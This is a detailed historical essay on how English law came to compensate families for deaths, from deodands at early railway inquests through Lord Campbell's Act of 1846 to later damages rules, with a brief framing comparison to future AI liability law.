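# How fatal-accident compensation law was rebuilt for railways and early motor cars, and what it suggests about the timing of AI liability law

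## Claims for a death before 1846, and the Sonning Cutting deodand

Fatal-accident compensation law decides whether the family of someone who dies in an accident can recover money from whoever caused it, and how much. Most industrial countries wrote these rules in the hundred years between the first passenger railways and the spread of the motor car. The English starting point is the Fatal Accidents Act of 1846, usually known as Lord Campbell's Act after its sponsor. In 1840 an English family whose father had been killed by a train could recover nothing from the railway in court, however careless the company had been. By the 1930s families in most industrial countries had a claim under statute, and many countries had also fixed who must insure and how much a claimant could receive. Lawmakers in 2026 face a comparable decision about whether to write liability rules for harm caused by artificial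 intelligence now or let judges work them out case by case.

Before the 1846 Act, juries made no awards to bereaved families, so the Act took none away. The juries that punished railway companies sat at inquests and imposed a forfeiture called a deodand, which went to the Crown or to a local landowner, and the family had no right to any of it.

### Courts, juries and kinds of liability

In an English criminal court, the Crown prosecutes someone for an offence, and a conviction brings punishment. In a civil court, a plaintiff sues a defendant, usually for money, called damages. A coachman who carelessly ran over a pedestrian might face both a prosecution and a lawsuit, and the relation between the two mattered a good deal if the pedestrian died.

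There were also two kinds of jury. In a civil case, a trial jury heard both sides under a judge's direction, decided whether the defendant was liable, and set the damages. A coroner's jury decided how a person had died, in a proceeding with no plaintiff or defendant. The coroner, a local officer who inquired into sudden deaths, summoned the jurors within days, usually to a public house near the place of death. They viewed the body and heard witnesses. They could blame anyone for the death, but they could not order anyone to compensate the family.

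Most accident claims depended on negligence, so the plaintiff had to prove that the defendant had failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm without any proof of carelessness. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Oliphant (2014), in *Tort Law, Risk, and Technological Innovation in England*, traces much of the English law of negligence to road accidents. Coach speeds rose from four or five miles an hour in 1750 to ten to fourteen by 1830, and collisions multiplied. The coachman was rarely worth suing, so injured people sued the firm that employed him.

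Judges carried this approach over to the railways. An injured passenger had to prove that the company or its staff had been careless, and in 1869 a court rejected the argument that a railway guaranteed its passengers' safety. A firm that carried goods for the public, by contrast, was liable for their loss without proof of carelessness, so in this respect the law protected a passenger's luggage better than the passenger. The best-known English example of strict liability, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), did not involve transport. Water from a reservoir had flooded a neighbour's mine, and the House of Lords held the reservoir's owner liable although he had not been personally negligent.

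A railway passenger who survived a crash in 1840 could therefore get compensation from the company by showing that a driver, a guard or a track worker had been careless. If the passenger died, this claim was no longer available.

### Why a death gave no claim

The leading case was *Baker v Bolton and others*, tried in December 1808. A man and his wife were riding on the roof of a stagecoach when it overturned. He was bruised, and she died about a month later. He sued the coach's owners for his own injuries and for the loss of his wife's "comfort, fellowship, and assistance". Lord Ellenborough, the Chief Justice, told the jury that it could compensate the husband for his bruises, and for the loss of his wife's company and his distress on her account, but only up to the moment she died. He ruled that in a civil court "the death of a human being could not be complained ...". The jury awarded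 the husband £100.

Ellenborough gave no reasons and cited no earlier case. He made the ruling during a trial, without the fuller argument that an appeal would have brought. It reached the law reports because John Campbell, a young barrister, was publishing accounts of trials at the time. Campbell later sponsored the 1846 Act as a peer. Gray, in *Barclay v Penberthy, the Rule in Baker v Bolton and the Action for Loss of Services*, cites the legal historian Peter Handford for the view that Campbell had a "lifelong commitment" to reforming the rule he had reported.

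The bar applied to employers as well as husbands. Under judge-made common law, a master could sue an outsider who injured his servant and recover for the lost work. Gray traces this claim to households in which servants lived with the master and he had something close to a property right in their labour. If the servant died of the injury, the master could recover nothing for work lost through the death.

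Lawyers have offered several explanations for the rule, but none fits the case easily. One is the old maxim *actio personalis moritur cum persona* (a personal action dies with the person). If the victim of an assault or a careless driver died, the executors could not take over the victim's claim. The maxim barred any lawsuit in a dead passenger's own name, but Baker was alive and suing for his own loss.

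Another explanation is that the civil wrong merged into the felony. Felonies were the gravest crimes, including murder and manslaughter, and a convicted felon forfeited his goods to the Crown. In *Higgins v Butcher*, early in the seventeenth century, judges refused to let a husband sue over a beating from which his wife had died. They reasoned that once the beating proved fatal it became an offence against the Crown, which absorbed the private wrong. This made practical sense, since a plaintiff could hardly collect from a man whose property the Crown had already taken. Later judges relaxed the doctrine until it did little more than make the plaintiff wait for the prosecution to finish. In any case, the owners of Baker's coach had committed no felony into which a civil claim could merge, since an overturned coach was ordinarily an accident, perhaps a careless one.

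A widow who asks for the wages her husband would have brought home is not asking a court to price his life, so her claim does not conflict with the remaining argument, that a human life is beyond price. Ellenborough had also just told a jury to put a figure on the loss of a wife's company for the weeks before she died, and it is not obvious why a jury could not do the same for the time after her death.

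Gray lists many critics of the rule, including W. S. Holdsworth, who wrote in 1916 that it came from confusing and misapplying two different legal rules. Malcolm Mason, a lawyer and independent scholar, goes further in an abstract that appeared in Legal History Blog's *Mason on Wrongful Death at Common Law* (2009). He rejects the maxim, the felony doctrine and the appeal to the pricelessness of life. He argues that the older English precedents, closely read, confirm that families did have a civil remedy, and that the practice of American courts supports this conclusion. He speculates that people came to believe otherwise because railway accidents increased and because Campbell was a better orator than lawyer. Judges have been less willing to abandon the rule. The House of Lords declined to overturn it during the First World War, and in 2012 the High Court of Australia still applied it to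 an employer who had lost two workers in an air crash.

Mason may well be right about the early precedents, but that makes little difference to what happened to families in the 1830s and 1840s, because lawyers and politicians took Ellenborough's ruling to be the law.

Other legal systems let relatives claim for a death, so the English rule was not inevitable. Scotland had kept its own courts and private law after the union with England, and there a widow or child could sue the person whose negligence had caused the death. They could recover for lost support and also receive solatium, an award for grief. A railway company therefore faced claims for fatal crashes in Scotland that it would not have faced in England. In France, the Civil Code of 1804 required anyone whose fault caused damage to another to repair it, and the courts let close relatives claim under this rule for their own loss.

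### The Haywards Heath crash of 1841

One accident shows how this worked in practice. On Saturday 2 October 1841, a train from London to Brighton, pulled by two engines, entered a cutting near Haywards Heath after days of heavy rain. The leading engine, a small four-wheeled one, began to rock and left the rails. Four people died. Two were firemen on the engines, and the others were Henry Palmer and Jane Watson, a butler and a housemaid, both aged 23. They were travelling in the open part of the carriage next to the engines with their employer, the surgeon and anatomist Dr Carpue, who was hurt but survived.

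The inquest opened on the Monday at an inn by the station. Cuckfield Connections' *1841* (2025), a page on a local-history site, reprints the Morning Herald's report. Twelve of the "resident gentry" made up the jury, and the railway's chairman, several directors, its engineer and its solicitor all attended. One engine driver blamed slippery rails and the four-wheeled engine, which he thought was top-heavy and liable to wobble. An assistant engineer of the company swore that the line had been in good repair. The jury found accidental death, imposed a deodand of one shilling on the engines, and added that four-wheeled engines of that type were unsafe and that the company should stop using them.

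Carpue's claim against the company was tried in December 1842 before Lord Denman, the Chief Justice, and a special jury. Cuckfield Connections' *1842* (2020) reprints a newspaper account of the trial. Carpue claimed that the company's servants had been negligent, so the case depended on both negligence and vicarious liability. His witnesses said the train was going at about thirty miles an hour over wet ground. Questioned by Carpue's counsel, the leading driver, who was 22, said he had been driving for only about a month when the accident happened. A former government inspector of railways said he did not think it safe to run two engines on one train. The company replied that accidents could happen without negligence, that the government had inspected the line before it opened, and that the speed had been nearer 23 miles an hour. Two doctors who had treated Carpue, then about 72, thought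 he would never practise again. The jury awarded him £250.

He could recover only for his own injuries. If Palmer and Watson had survived with crushed legs, each could have sued the company, and Carpue could also have sued for the loss of their services. Their deaths extinguished all of those claims, and their parents had none of their own. The most the law required the company to pay for the four deaths was a shilling, which was not for the families.

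According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the MP William Ewart asked the Attorney-General, Sir Frederick Pollock, on 21 February 1842 whether the government meant to correct the "anomaly" that people injured on railways could obtain compensation but the families of those who died could not. Pollock replied that he was not aware of any such intention. Ten months later he led Carpue's case against the railway.

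### How a coroner's jury set a deodand

The deodand was much older than the railways. Named from the Latin for a thing to be given to God, it was the forfeiture of an object or animal that had caused a death, or of its value. Kirton-Darling, in *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, a history of its abolition, finds the first official mention in a text of 1275–76 and shows that juries largely improvised the practice. In 1272 a Bedfordshire man climbed into a church belfry after two pigeons and fell to his death through an opening inside it. The jury declared the ladder he had climbed a deodand, valued at sixpence, although it had played no part in the fall.

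By the 1840s, the jury would generally hear the evidence, return its verdict on the death and decide whether to name an object as a deodand. Jurists held that the object must have "moved to the death", but juries applied this test loosely and could choose a single wagon from a train. The jurors then valued the object. In railway cases they wanted the owner to pay that sum, since nobody expected a company to hand over a locomotive. The coroner recorded the result in a formal document, the inquisition, which the jurors signed.

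The money belonged in principle to the Crown, but in many places the Crown had long ago granted its right to the local lord of the manor, who then had to claim it. After a fatal accident on the Eastern Counties Railway in 1840, The Spectator, a London weekly, reported that a Mr Towers, lord of the manor of South Weald, had claimed the deodand and was said to be planning to divide it among the widows of three of the dead. One juror had heard that the company did not intend to pay anything.

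Bereaved families did sometimes benefit. Kirton-Darling gives two London cases from 1825 in which widows received the deodand, one of £50 on a coach and horses and one of £10 on a cask of ginger. In 1833 a jury apparently got a shipowner to support a widow by threatening to impose a deodand. The legal historian H. Smith, whom Kirton-Darling cites, saw in such cases a slow and haphazard movement towards a system of compensation. That reading is probably too generous for railway deaths. Payment to the family depended on the jury's mood and then on the goodwill of whoever held the right to the deodand, and the family had no power to compel either of them.

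The outcome also depended on the judges. A company that objected to a deodand could ask the Court of Queen's Bench, the senior court that supervised coroners, to quash the inquisition. The judges reviewed the document, and in the early 1840s they repeatedly found technical faults in inquisitions that carried large sums. Lord Denman annulled a deodand of £800 in 1842. Kirton-Darling names successful challenges in cases involving the Leeds and Selby, Great Western and Midland companies, but the Grand Junction company's appeal failed in 1839.

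Railway companies prepared to contest the verdict from the first day of the inquest, and nearly always sent a lawyer and a director. At an inquest near Nottingham in 1844, after two trains had collided head-on in fog, a gatekeeper began to say he had warned officials not to let one of them start. The railway's lawyer told the jury that if the coroner's notes were filled with improper evidence, and a higher court could see that the verdict rested on it, he had no doubt the whole proceedings "would be immediately quashed". The Spectator reported that the court agreed to strike the gatekeeper's answer from the notes.

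### Sonning Cutting, 24 December 1841

The Great Western Railway had its first serious accident twelve weeks after Haywards Heath. A goods train left Paddington for Bristol at about half past four in the morning on Christmas Eve. *Sonning Cutting*, by the Friends of the National Railway Museum, lists the engine *Hecla* and its tender, followed by two third-class passenger carriages, a station truck and seventeen wagons, some of them carrying 800 barrels of oysters and baskets of fish for Christmas. The carriages were open converted luggage trucks, with seats eighteen inches off the floor and sides two feet high. About 38 people were in them. The Spectator reported the next day that they were chiefly stonemasons with their wives. Most of those who died were masons going home from work in London.

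Just before seven, near Reading, the train entered a cutting nearly sixty feet deep. Rain had soaked the ground, and since the last train passed, part of the bank had slid onto the track, covering it about two to four feet deep. The engine left the rails and stopped almost at once, but the loaded wagons behind kept moving. They threw the passengers out of their low-sided trucks and drove over and into them. Eight people died at the scene, and a ninth, Richard Woolley, died in hospital in Reading six days later. The driver and fireman were unhurt.

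The inquest on the first eight deaths met that afternoon at an inn near the cutting, adjourned, and finished on 28 December. Charles Russell, the railway's chairman, attended with its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel. Robert Palmer, the local MP, was also there, and as lord of the manor of Sonning he stood to receive any deodand.

The jury considered two questions, the first being whether the company should have foreseen the slip. A labourer who crossed a footbridge over the cutting twice a day had noticed the bank bulging about a fortnight earlier, and a bricklayer had seen earth lying beside the rails. A railway employee confirmed that there had been an earlier slip at that place, which he and four men had drained. He said the company had posted a night watchman there until the repair was finished. Brunel answered that the slip which caused the accident was a new one close to the old.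 At the later inquest on Woolley he added that it had come without warning, and that a stone about two feet square had fallen with the soil and thrown the engine off the line.

The other question was why the passengers were riding between the engine and the heavy wagons. Brunel said that this was the safest place for them, because passengers at the rear would take the blow if another train ran into the back of theirs. It was a serious argument, since signalling was primitive and such collisions did happen. But he was reasoning about all journeys, and the jurors were considering one in which the position of the carriages had been fatal. They were not the only people to doubt him. John Hardy, an MP who had been in the same carriage as Carpue's servants at Haywards Heath, had already tried to get Parliament to require trucks between the engine and the passengers.

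The jury found accidental death and imposed a deodand of £1,000 on the engine, tender and carriages. The coroner was reluctant about the award and would not disclose its grounds, which came out later. The jurors thought "great blame" attached to the company for placing the passengers so near the engine, and that it had neglected to keep a sufficient watch on the cutting. The jury at Reading also found Woolley's death accidental, thought a watchman might have prevented it, and imposed a further £100.

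This explains why some accounts give £1,000 and others £1,100. Two juries made two awards, and £1,100 is the total.

Sources also disagree about what became of the money. Friends of the NRM says the company appealed and had the £1,000 substantially reduced, but the better evidence is that it paid nothing. Kirton-Darling lists a Great Western case among those in which the Queen's Bench struck down large deodands, and reports that the historian T. Sutton searched the company's accounts and found no apparent payment to Palmer. The accounts do show payments for the hospital bills of the injured. The courts struck down both awards.

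The Times, however, had reported that friends of the nine dead would receive £100 each, and petitions began to reach Palmer. He wrote to the newspaper that it was questionable whether the deodand would belong to him, and that it was too early to say how it would be distributed. He thought it unkind to raise hopes of money that would probably never arrive.

The accident led to changes in railway carriages. Sir Frederic Smith investigated it for the Board of Trade, the government department that inspected railways. He recommended that the sides and ends of passenger carriages stand at least four and a half feet above the floor, and that all vehicles have spring buffers. The disaster also influenced an Act of 1844 that required companies to run cheap daily trains with better conditions for poorer travellers. None of this compensated the masons' widows, and the Board had no power to award them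 money.

### What other juries imposed

Sonning came in the middle of a short, steep rise in railway deodands. The first on record, in 1833, was £2. A law magazine noted in 1841 that during the previous year the sums had climbed to £500, £800 and finally £2,000, and at some point a jury imposed £1,400 on the Stockton and Darlington Railway. The awards whose circumstances are clearest are these:

| Accident | Deaths | Deodand | What became of it | Source |
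|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canterbury and Whitstable line, 1833 | 1 | £2 on one wagon and its load of sand | Unknown | Kirton-Darling |
| Harrow, London and Birmingham Railway, 1840 | 2 | £2,000 on two engines and tenders | Quashed | The Spectator; Kirton-Darling |
| Haywards Heath, October 1841 | 4 | One shilling on the engines | Unknown | Cuckfield Connections |
| Sonning Cutting, December 1841 | 9 | £1,000 and £100 on the train | Quashed | Kirton-Darling |

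The sums bear no relation to the number of dead or to what the families had lost. Smith argued that juries had little choice about the large figures, because the old rule bound them to name whatever had moved to the death, which included the train, and trains were expensive. Kirton-Darling doubts this, since a jury could always pick out a part of the train or set a low value. The shilling at Haywards Heath supports Kirton-Darling. Nobody can have believed that two locomotives were worth a shilling, so the figure must have expressed the jurors' view of the company's blame. A London jury was open about the practice after a steam carriage belonging to the inventor Sir George Cayley ran out of control into a silversmith's shop and fatally injured the man steering it. The Spectator reported that the jury set £10 on the vehicle to show that it disapproved of such carriages on common roads.

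The Harrow case went furthest. A driver named Joseph Simpson ran his engine past a red light and into a train ahead of him, killing himself and a man named Dawson. His fireman told the inquest that Simpson had passed stop signals before, and had once knocked down a red board set up between the rails to halt him. The jurors returned a verdict of wilful murder against Simpson, and blamed the company's directors for keeping such a man on and for giving printed instructions to workers who could not read. The agent of the lord of the manor, who had come to the inquest for the purpose, claimed the £2,000 on the spot.

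The coroner was Thomas Wakley, a surgeon, radical MP and founder of the medical journal *The Lancet*. In the Commons in 1846 he described a £2,000 deodand that one of his juries had imposed on a railway for retaining an employee with a record of gross offences. He did not name the case, but the sum and the facts match Harrow. He had taken unusual care over the inquisition because he knew how the Queen's Bench treated such verdicts. The Attorney-General and another leading lawyer had advised him that it would stand. The company challenged it, and he told the House that the judges treated it as "almost worse than waste paper".

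## Lord Campbell's Act of 1846

Wakley told MPs about the Harrow deodand on 22 July 1846 because they were considering two bills. One would abolish deodands, and the other, which became the Fatal Accidents Act, would let the family of a person killed by someone else's wrong sue for their own loss. Both bills had failed in 1845, when the second was not yet Campbell's.

### Lord Lyttelton's bill

The bill Campbell introduced on 24 February 1845 dealt only with deodands. In his speech that day, recorded in Hansard, he said he had intended to add a right of action for families, but another peer, Lord Lyttelton, had already prepared a bill on the subject and he did not want to take it out of Lyttelton's hands. If the House merged the two bills, he would be happy for the result to be remembered under Lyttelton's name. The usual account that Campbell introduced the compensation bill in 1845, which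 Wikipedia's *Fatal Accidents Act 1846* follows, is therefore wrong.

Campbell complained that inquest juries had reversed the law of deodand. In strict law, a deodand had nothing to do with blame. If someone took a man's sword without his permission and killed with it, the innocent owner still lost the sword. No deodand was due when culpable negligence made a death manslaughter. Juries, however, imposed a deodand only when they thought the owner careless. A jury that recorded gross negligence and imposed a deodand contradicted itself, because it should have returned a verdict of manslaughter against whoever was negligent. Campbell said the Queen's Bench had quashed nearly all such inquisitions for ten years.

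Campbell thought the deodand's only merit was that it might frighten coach owners and railway directors into taking care, so he would not abolish it unless victims' families got a right of action in its place.

Lyttelton moved his own bill on 21 April 1845. According to Hansard, he proposed to give the victim's family, or his parents if he left no wife or child, the remedy he would have had if he had survived. Lyttelton said that French law already did this and that juries would soon learn to assess damages for a death as well as they did for an injury. The Lord Chancellor, who headed the judiciary and presided over the Lords, supported the principle but said that if a murdered man's children could claim compensation, someone would have to ask the government to postpone the murderer's execution.

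The Lords passed both bills on 17 June 1845. Hansard lists at least six private railway bills at the same sitting, a sign of how fast the industry was growing. Edward Bouverie, the MP for Kilmarnock, took charge of the compensation bill in the Commons. On 23 July a committee of the whole House agreed to every clause, although none of the government's lawyers was there. According to Hansard, the Chancellor of the Exchequer explained that they had expected a debate on New Zealand to come first. Neither bill became law that session.

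### The debates of 1846

Campbell took over both measures the next year and moved their second reading on 24 April 1846. He thought it "highly discreditable" that English law still gave a remedy for a broken leg but none for a death. Wakley, an experienced coroner, had authorised him to say that the law of deodands did no good whatever. Campbell also warned the peers that many members of the Commons owned railway shares. He had heard that one company could muster eighty votes there against the compensation bill.

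Lord Brougham, a former Lord Chancellor, attacked the idea that human life is beyond price. He said that judges refused to award anything for a life because they could not award an infinite sum, so the argument "made life either infinitely valuable, or of no value whatever". Hansard records no reply in defence of the old rule.

At the third reading, on 7 May, Campbell joked that if a railway broke the Lord Chancellor's leg, the company would be extremely sorry, because he could sue, but it "would not care one farthing" if it killed him. According to Hansard, Lord Denman said that deodands were the only existing security against deaths from reckless conduct, so abolishing them was a strong argument for the compensation bill.

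The bill met more resistance in the Commons, mostly on legal points. On 22 July Sir Frederic Thesiger, Attorney General until that summer's change of government, pointed out that the bill gave a widow a third of the damages and the children two thirds, even if the children were independent and the whole loss was hers. He also thought that, as drafted, it would make only the person who caused the death liable, not that person's employer. Sir James Graham worried that if one badly paid worker's inattention caused a coal mine explosion that killed ninety men, the owners might face eighty or ninety lawsuits, some from next of kin on the other side of the world who had lost nothing. Lord Sandon asked what would happen if a widow remarried and the money went in "a drunken frolic".

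The new Attorney General raised the point that mattered most later. He said that if a railway accident killed both an artisan who supported his family on weekly wages and a man with an income of £10,000 a year, the company would have to pay their families very different sums for the same wrong.

The Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief law officer, replied that, as he understood it, the bill created no new ground of liability. He said that in Scotland only near relatives ever recovered damages, and that this had caused no trouble in practice. He had recently acted for a railway in such a claim and advised it to settle, with £1,000 for the children and a large sum for the widow. Wakley supported the principle but said he had scarcely ever seen a bill "more carelessly drawn", and he wanted a select committee to revise it. Hansard records that the sitting ended when a count found too few members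 present to continue.

A committee made up mainly of lawyers then rewrote the main clauses, and the Act meets most of these complaints. It names the relatives who can benefit instead of using the vague "next of kin", lets the jury divide the money among them, and allows only one action for each death. It also holds liable anyone who would have been liable to the victim had the victim survived, which includes the employer.

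Both bills passed the Commons on 11 August 1846. The Deodands Act received royal assent on 18 August and ended the forfeitures from 1 September. In its preamble, Parliament described the old law as "unreasonable and inconvenient" (UK Parliament, *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)*). On 21 August the Lords accepted the Commons' changes to the compensation bill, and Campbell predicted that juries would now be able to award enough to "read such companies a proper lesson" (Hansard). The compensation bill became law on 26 August. From then until 1 September, a railway could in theory have faced both a deodand and a family's claim.

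### What the railways gained

Abolishing deodands seems to have saved the railway companies very little money, though it is commonly read as a concession to them. Wikipedia's article, for instance, describes it as softening their hostility to some extent. Lord Granville Somerset told the Commons that deodands brought the Crown £700 or £800 a year. That figure covered all kinds of fatal accident but excluded deodands paid to lords of manors and towns. According to Hansard, the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, replied that the right was worth little because judges quashed almost every deodand that juries imposed.

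Dickens Journals Online, an archive of the magazines that Charles Dickens edited, has a report of an early trial under the new Act, over the death of a passenger named Carati. His train had run off the line at 40 miles an hour, where some sleepers had decayed and bolts were loose. The company stopped the trial by offering £3,000, about four years of the Crown's income from deodands, and the verdict divided the money between the widow and children. The company also settled five other actions from the same accident, for £4,300 in all.

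The companies no longer had to pay lawyers to overturn inquisitions or face newspaper reports that a jury had fined them £2,000. But a jury could still blame them publicly for a death, and these benefits were small compared with what they now owed to families.

The open opposition to abolishing deodands came from elsewhere. Hansard lists a petition against the bill from the mayor, aldermen and burgesses of Liverpool, which drew income from deodands. Somerset objected on behalf of the Crown and private owners. James Stuart Wortley, another MP, thought deodands gave the poor cheap and ready compensation, and wanted a committee to study the whole subject. The Attorney General answered that the size of a deodand depended on the value of the object, not the extent of the harm, and that the lords of manors would demand compensation if Parliament redirected the money to families. Wortley lost by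 51 votes to 6.

So the eighty railway votes did not appear in that division, or on the afternoon when the House had too few members to continue. Private pressure may still have helped to stop the bills in 1845, but the recorded reason for tying them together was safety, as Campbell and Denman did not want to remove one deterrent before they had another.

Accounts of the Act also mention the 1846 Select Committee on Railway Labourers, which inquired into the men who built the lines. The committee can't have started the reform, because the Lords had already passed both bills in June 1845. No speaker in the main debates of 1846 relied on it either. At most it added to a general unease about deaths on the railways. The labourers were among those the Act helped least, since a family could claim only if the victim could have sued had he lived, and the courts often barred a worker from suing his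 employer over a workmate's carelessness.

### The Act clause by clause

The first of the Act's six sections removed the bar on suing for a death. Under UK Parliament's *Fatal Accidents Act 1846*, if a "wrongful Act, Neglect, or Default" caused a death and the victim could have sued for his injuries had he lived, whoever would have been liable to him was now liable for the death.

If the Act had been in force during the Haywards Heath crash, the parents of Dr Carpue's butler and housemaid could have relied on the evidence of negligence that won Carpue his damages. Any defence the company had against a living passenger would also have worked against the parents. For example, a family got nothing if the victim's own carelessness had contributed to the accident.

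The section applied even where the killing was a felony, which ended the old argument that the civil wrong merged into the crime.

Under the second section, the executor or administrator, the person legally in charge of the dead person's estate, sued for the benefit of the wife, husband, parents and children. The jury could give such damages as it thought "proportioned to the injury resulting from such death" to each of the relatives, and it then divided the total among them. Because the money compensated the relatives for their own loss, the dead man's creditors had no claim on it. Most later argument was about the quoted phrase, which is in the copy of the Act that New South Wales passed in 1847 (NSW Legislation).

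The remaining sections were shorter. An 1861 article in Dickens Journals Online summarises them:

- The third allowed only one action for each death, which had to begin within twelve months.
- The fourth entitled the defendant to full particulars of the claim and of the people claiming.
- The fifth made clear that companies were liable, and defined "parent" to include grandparents and step-parents, and "child" to include grandchildren and stepchildren.
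- The sixth brought the Act into force at once and excluded Scotland, where relatives already had their own, wider claim.

The article criticized the list of relatives as too short. A niece who depended entirely on her uncle could recover nothing for his death, however reckless the railway had been. Brothers and sisters had no claim either.

Parliament left the rest of accident law as it was. Without strict liability, a widow still had to prove that someone had been careless, and she might well have failed after a landslip like the one at Sonning Cutting. Parliament set no damages cap or scale of payments, so neither side could know beforehand what a death would cost. It also did not require anyone to insure. A railway company could usually pay what a jury awarded, but a carter who ran over a father might be judgment-proof (too poor to pay), which would make the family's new right worthless.

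The Act also let only executors sue, so a family could lose its claim if the executor did nothing. An amending Act of 1864 let the relatives sue if no executor had done so within six months.

### How the courts read "injury"

Lord Campbell's Act told juries to award damages in proportion to the "injury" from a death. In *Blake v Midland Railway* (1852), where a widow had sued over her husband's death, the Court of Queen's Bench held that the jury could award nothing for her mental suffering. Scottish law, by contrast, allowed damages for grief. The court reasoned partly from the Act's title, which referred to compensating families, not consoling them. It also feared that juries would ruin defendants if they had to put a price on the anguish of a widow and each of her children.

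Damages under the Act were limited to pecuniary loss, meaning the money or services that the relatives could have expected from the dead person. The case for excluding grief is not conclusive, since the Scottish courts showed that compensation can cover it, and juries already put a figure on pain whenever an injured passenger sued. But grief is hard to measure and easy to exaggerate, and the rule made awards more predictable under an Act that set no cap.

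The result was sometimes harsh. In a British Columbia case that Landscapes of Injustice (1942) reproduces, a husband complained that he had received only $125 for his wife's death and nothing for the loss of her companionship. The judge said the court had several times awarded husbands damages for that loss when a wife was injured but, relying on *Blake*, he thought it perfectly clear that none were available once she had died. Lord Ellenborough had left the stagecoach passenger in *Baker v Bolton* in the same position 134 years earlier. The Supreme Court of Canada had taken the same view in 1887, when it ordered a new trial in a Quebec railway case because a widow and daughter could not recover for bereavement.

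Courts also had to decide how certain the financial loss had to be. In *George Franklin, Administrator Of Thomas Franklin, Deceased v The South Eastern Railway* (1858), the claimant was an old and infirm father. According to Wikipedia's *Franklin v South Eastern Railway*, he received 3s. 6d. a week (£9 2s. a year) for carrying coals to hospital wards, but could not manage the work, so his son did it for him. The son, who was young and earning good wages of his own, died on the railway. He had no legal duty to go on helping, but the court upheld the claim because the father had a reasonable expectation of benefit from his son's continued life.

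Sir Frederick Pollock, by then a senior judge, gave the judgment. As Attorney General in 1842, he had told the Commons that he knew of no plan to help such families. A later judgment published by Federal Judicial Affairs Canada quotes his limits on the rule. A parent might recover damages even if the son had never given him anything, because an expectation of benefit was enough. But a jury "ought not to make a guess", and had to be satisfied that the parent had suffered a real and appreciable loss of money or its equivalent. In *Taff Vale Railway v Jenkins* (1913), the House of Lords confirmed that the rule allowed damages for a reasonable expectation of financial benefit but nothing for injured feelings.

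### From an income to a sum

In an invented case that illustrates how the rule measured loss, a mason of 35 earns 25 shillings a week, or £65 a year, and has a wife and two young children. He spends about a third of his wages on himself, so his family gets roughly £43 a year. If he is killed but would otherwise have worked until he was 60, the family loses 25 years of that support, or about £1,083.

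A lump sum paid now can earn interest, however, so the family needs less than £1,083 to replace the income. At 4 per cent, about £677 would provide £43 a year for 25 years before running out. A jury could reasonably deduct something for the chance that the mason would have fallen ill, lost his job or died early anyway. If it settled on £600, it might give £400 to the widow, who would have depended on him longest, and £100 to each child.

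Suppose another passenger is a lawyer, also 35, with the same family and an income of £1,000 a year. If he too spends a third on himself, the same calculation gives about £10,400 before any reduction. As in the Attorney General's example of the artisan and the rich man, the same negligence costs the railway about fifteen times as much for the lawyer as for the first passenger. If a third passenger is a bachelor who supports nobody, the company owes nothing under the Act for his death, however much his parents grieve for him.

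Victorian juries did not have to explain how they calculated damages, and they often named a round figure. This made it hard to tell whether an award followed the pecuniary rule or the jury's sympathy, and companies had good reason to suspect sympathy. The largest awards made this dispute public in the 1860s.

### The successor Act and the bereavement award

The 1846 Act lasted, with amendments, for 130 years. In 1959 Parliament added brothers, sisters, uncles, aunts and their descendants to the relatives who could benefit, and told courts to ignore insurance money and pensions that the family received because of the death. The Fatal Accidents Act 1976 replaced the earlier statutes and still governs claims in England and Wales. As before, a claim depends on whether the victim could have sued if they had lived, and the current text on UK Parliament's statute pages keeps the old formula of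 damages "proportioned to the injury resulting from the death".

Awards for financial dependency can now be very large because the courts count unpaid care as well as wages. Solicitors Journal's *Burgess v Sikorski* reports a 2026 judgment in which the High Court assessed the loss to the dependants of a carer, Michelle Griffiths, at £1,501,588. She had died after a council vehicle struck her in 2021, leaving two adult sons with learning disabilities. The court included the cost of professionals to manage the sons' affairs. It then deducted 30 per cent for her share of the blame, leaving about £1.05 million. Under the 1846 rules, her carelessness would have defeated the claim.

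Parliament did not allow damages for grief until 1982, when it added bereavement damages to the 1976 Act. The payment is fixed, so courts don't have to compare one widow's distress with another's. The sum in UK Parliament's *Fatal Accidents Act 1976* (1976) has been £15,120 since May 2020. It goes to the husband, wife or civil partner, or to a partner who had lived with the deceased for at least two years. If the deceased was a minor who had never married, it goes to the parents, or to the mother alone if the parents were not married to each other. A child who loses a parent gets no bereavement award.

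In 1999 the Law Commission, the official body that proposes changes to English law, recommended making more relatives eligible for the bereavement award, according to Solicitors Journal's *It's time to modernise the Fatal Accidents Act*. In an answer of 12 June 2026, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Accidents* (2026), the justice minister Sarah Sackman said that the payment acknowledges grief and is not meant to value a life, and that there were no plans to review the amount. The government has committed to changing the rule that excludes unmarried fathers but has set no date, according to Batey in *Unmarried Fathers Set to Become Eligible for Bereavement Damages*.

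## The £13,000 verdict of 1861 and the railways' campaign against the Act

In April 1860 a rail broke under a Great Northern Railway train at Hatfield, north of London. The passengers killed included a landowner named Pym, and in June 1861 a jury awarded his family £13,000 under Lord Campbell's Act. The railway companies had complained about such awards for years, and people outside the industry also found this one hard to defend. The companies spent the next decade asking Parliament to limit damages, with little success.

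### Pym v Great Northern Railway

Rails then often had the same shape top and bottom, so a company could turn a worn one over and reuse it. The Hatfield rail had cracked at both ends, but the company had patched it and put it back with the unworn side up. *All the Year Round*, Dickens's weekly magazine, estimated that this saved about thirteen shillings, in an article on the case reproduced by Dickens Journals Online.

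Negligence was therefore easy to prove. Damages were harder to prove because Pym's wealth was in property, which remained after his death. He was 41, with an income of almost £4,000 a year, a wife and nine children, the eldest thirteen and the youngest two months old. He had left no will, so most of the property went to his eldest son. The widow had £1,000 a year for life. Each of the eight younger children had £100 a year, but only until their mother died, when everything passed to their brother.

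Under the pecuniary-loss rule, the younger children claimed for the education their father would have paid for, his help in establishing them in professions, and whatever he would have left them in his will. The jury gave £1,000 to the widow, £1,500 to each of the eight younger children, and nothing to the heir.

The litigation ran for two more years. *Compassion Without Compensation* (Raw, 2013), a thesis on Victorian judges and novelists, lists reports of it from 1861, 1862 and 1863. The company had a respectable argument that the family as a whole was not much poorer, because the estate still existed. The Court of Queen's Bench rejected this in 1862, and an appeal court, the Exchequer Chamber, upheld that decision in 1863. The judges held that the Act compensated each relative for his or her own loss. A younger child could recover even though her brother had gained, and the loss of schooling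 and comforts that a father's income would have bought counted as a financial loss.

The family may not have kept the whole sum. According to Hansard, George Shaw Lefevre, a junior minister at the Board of Trade, told the Commons in 1870 that they had obtained £12,000. The eight children's shares add up to exactly that amount, so the widow may have lost her £1,000, or Shaw Lefevre may have misremembered.

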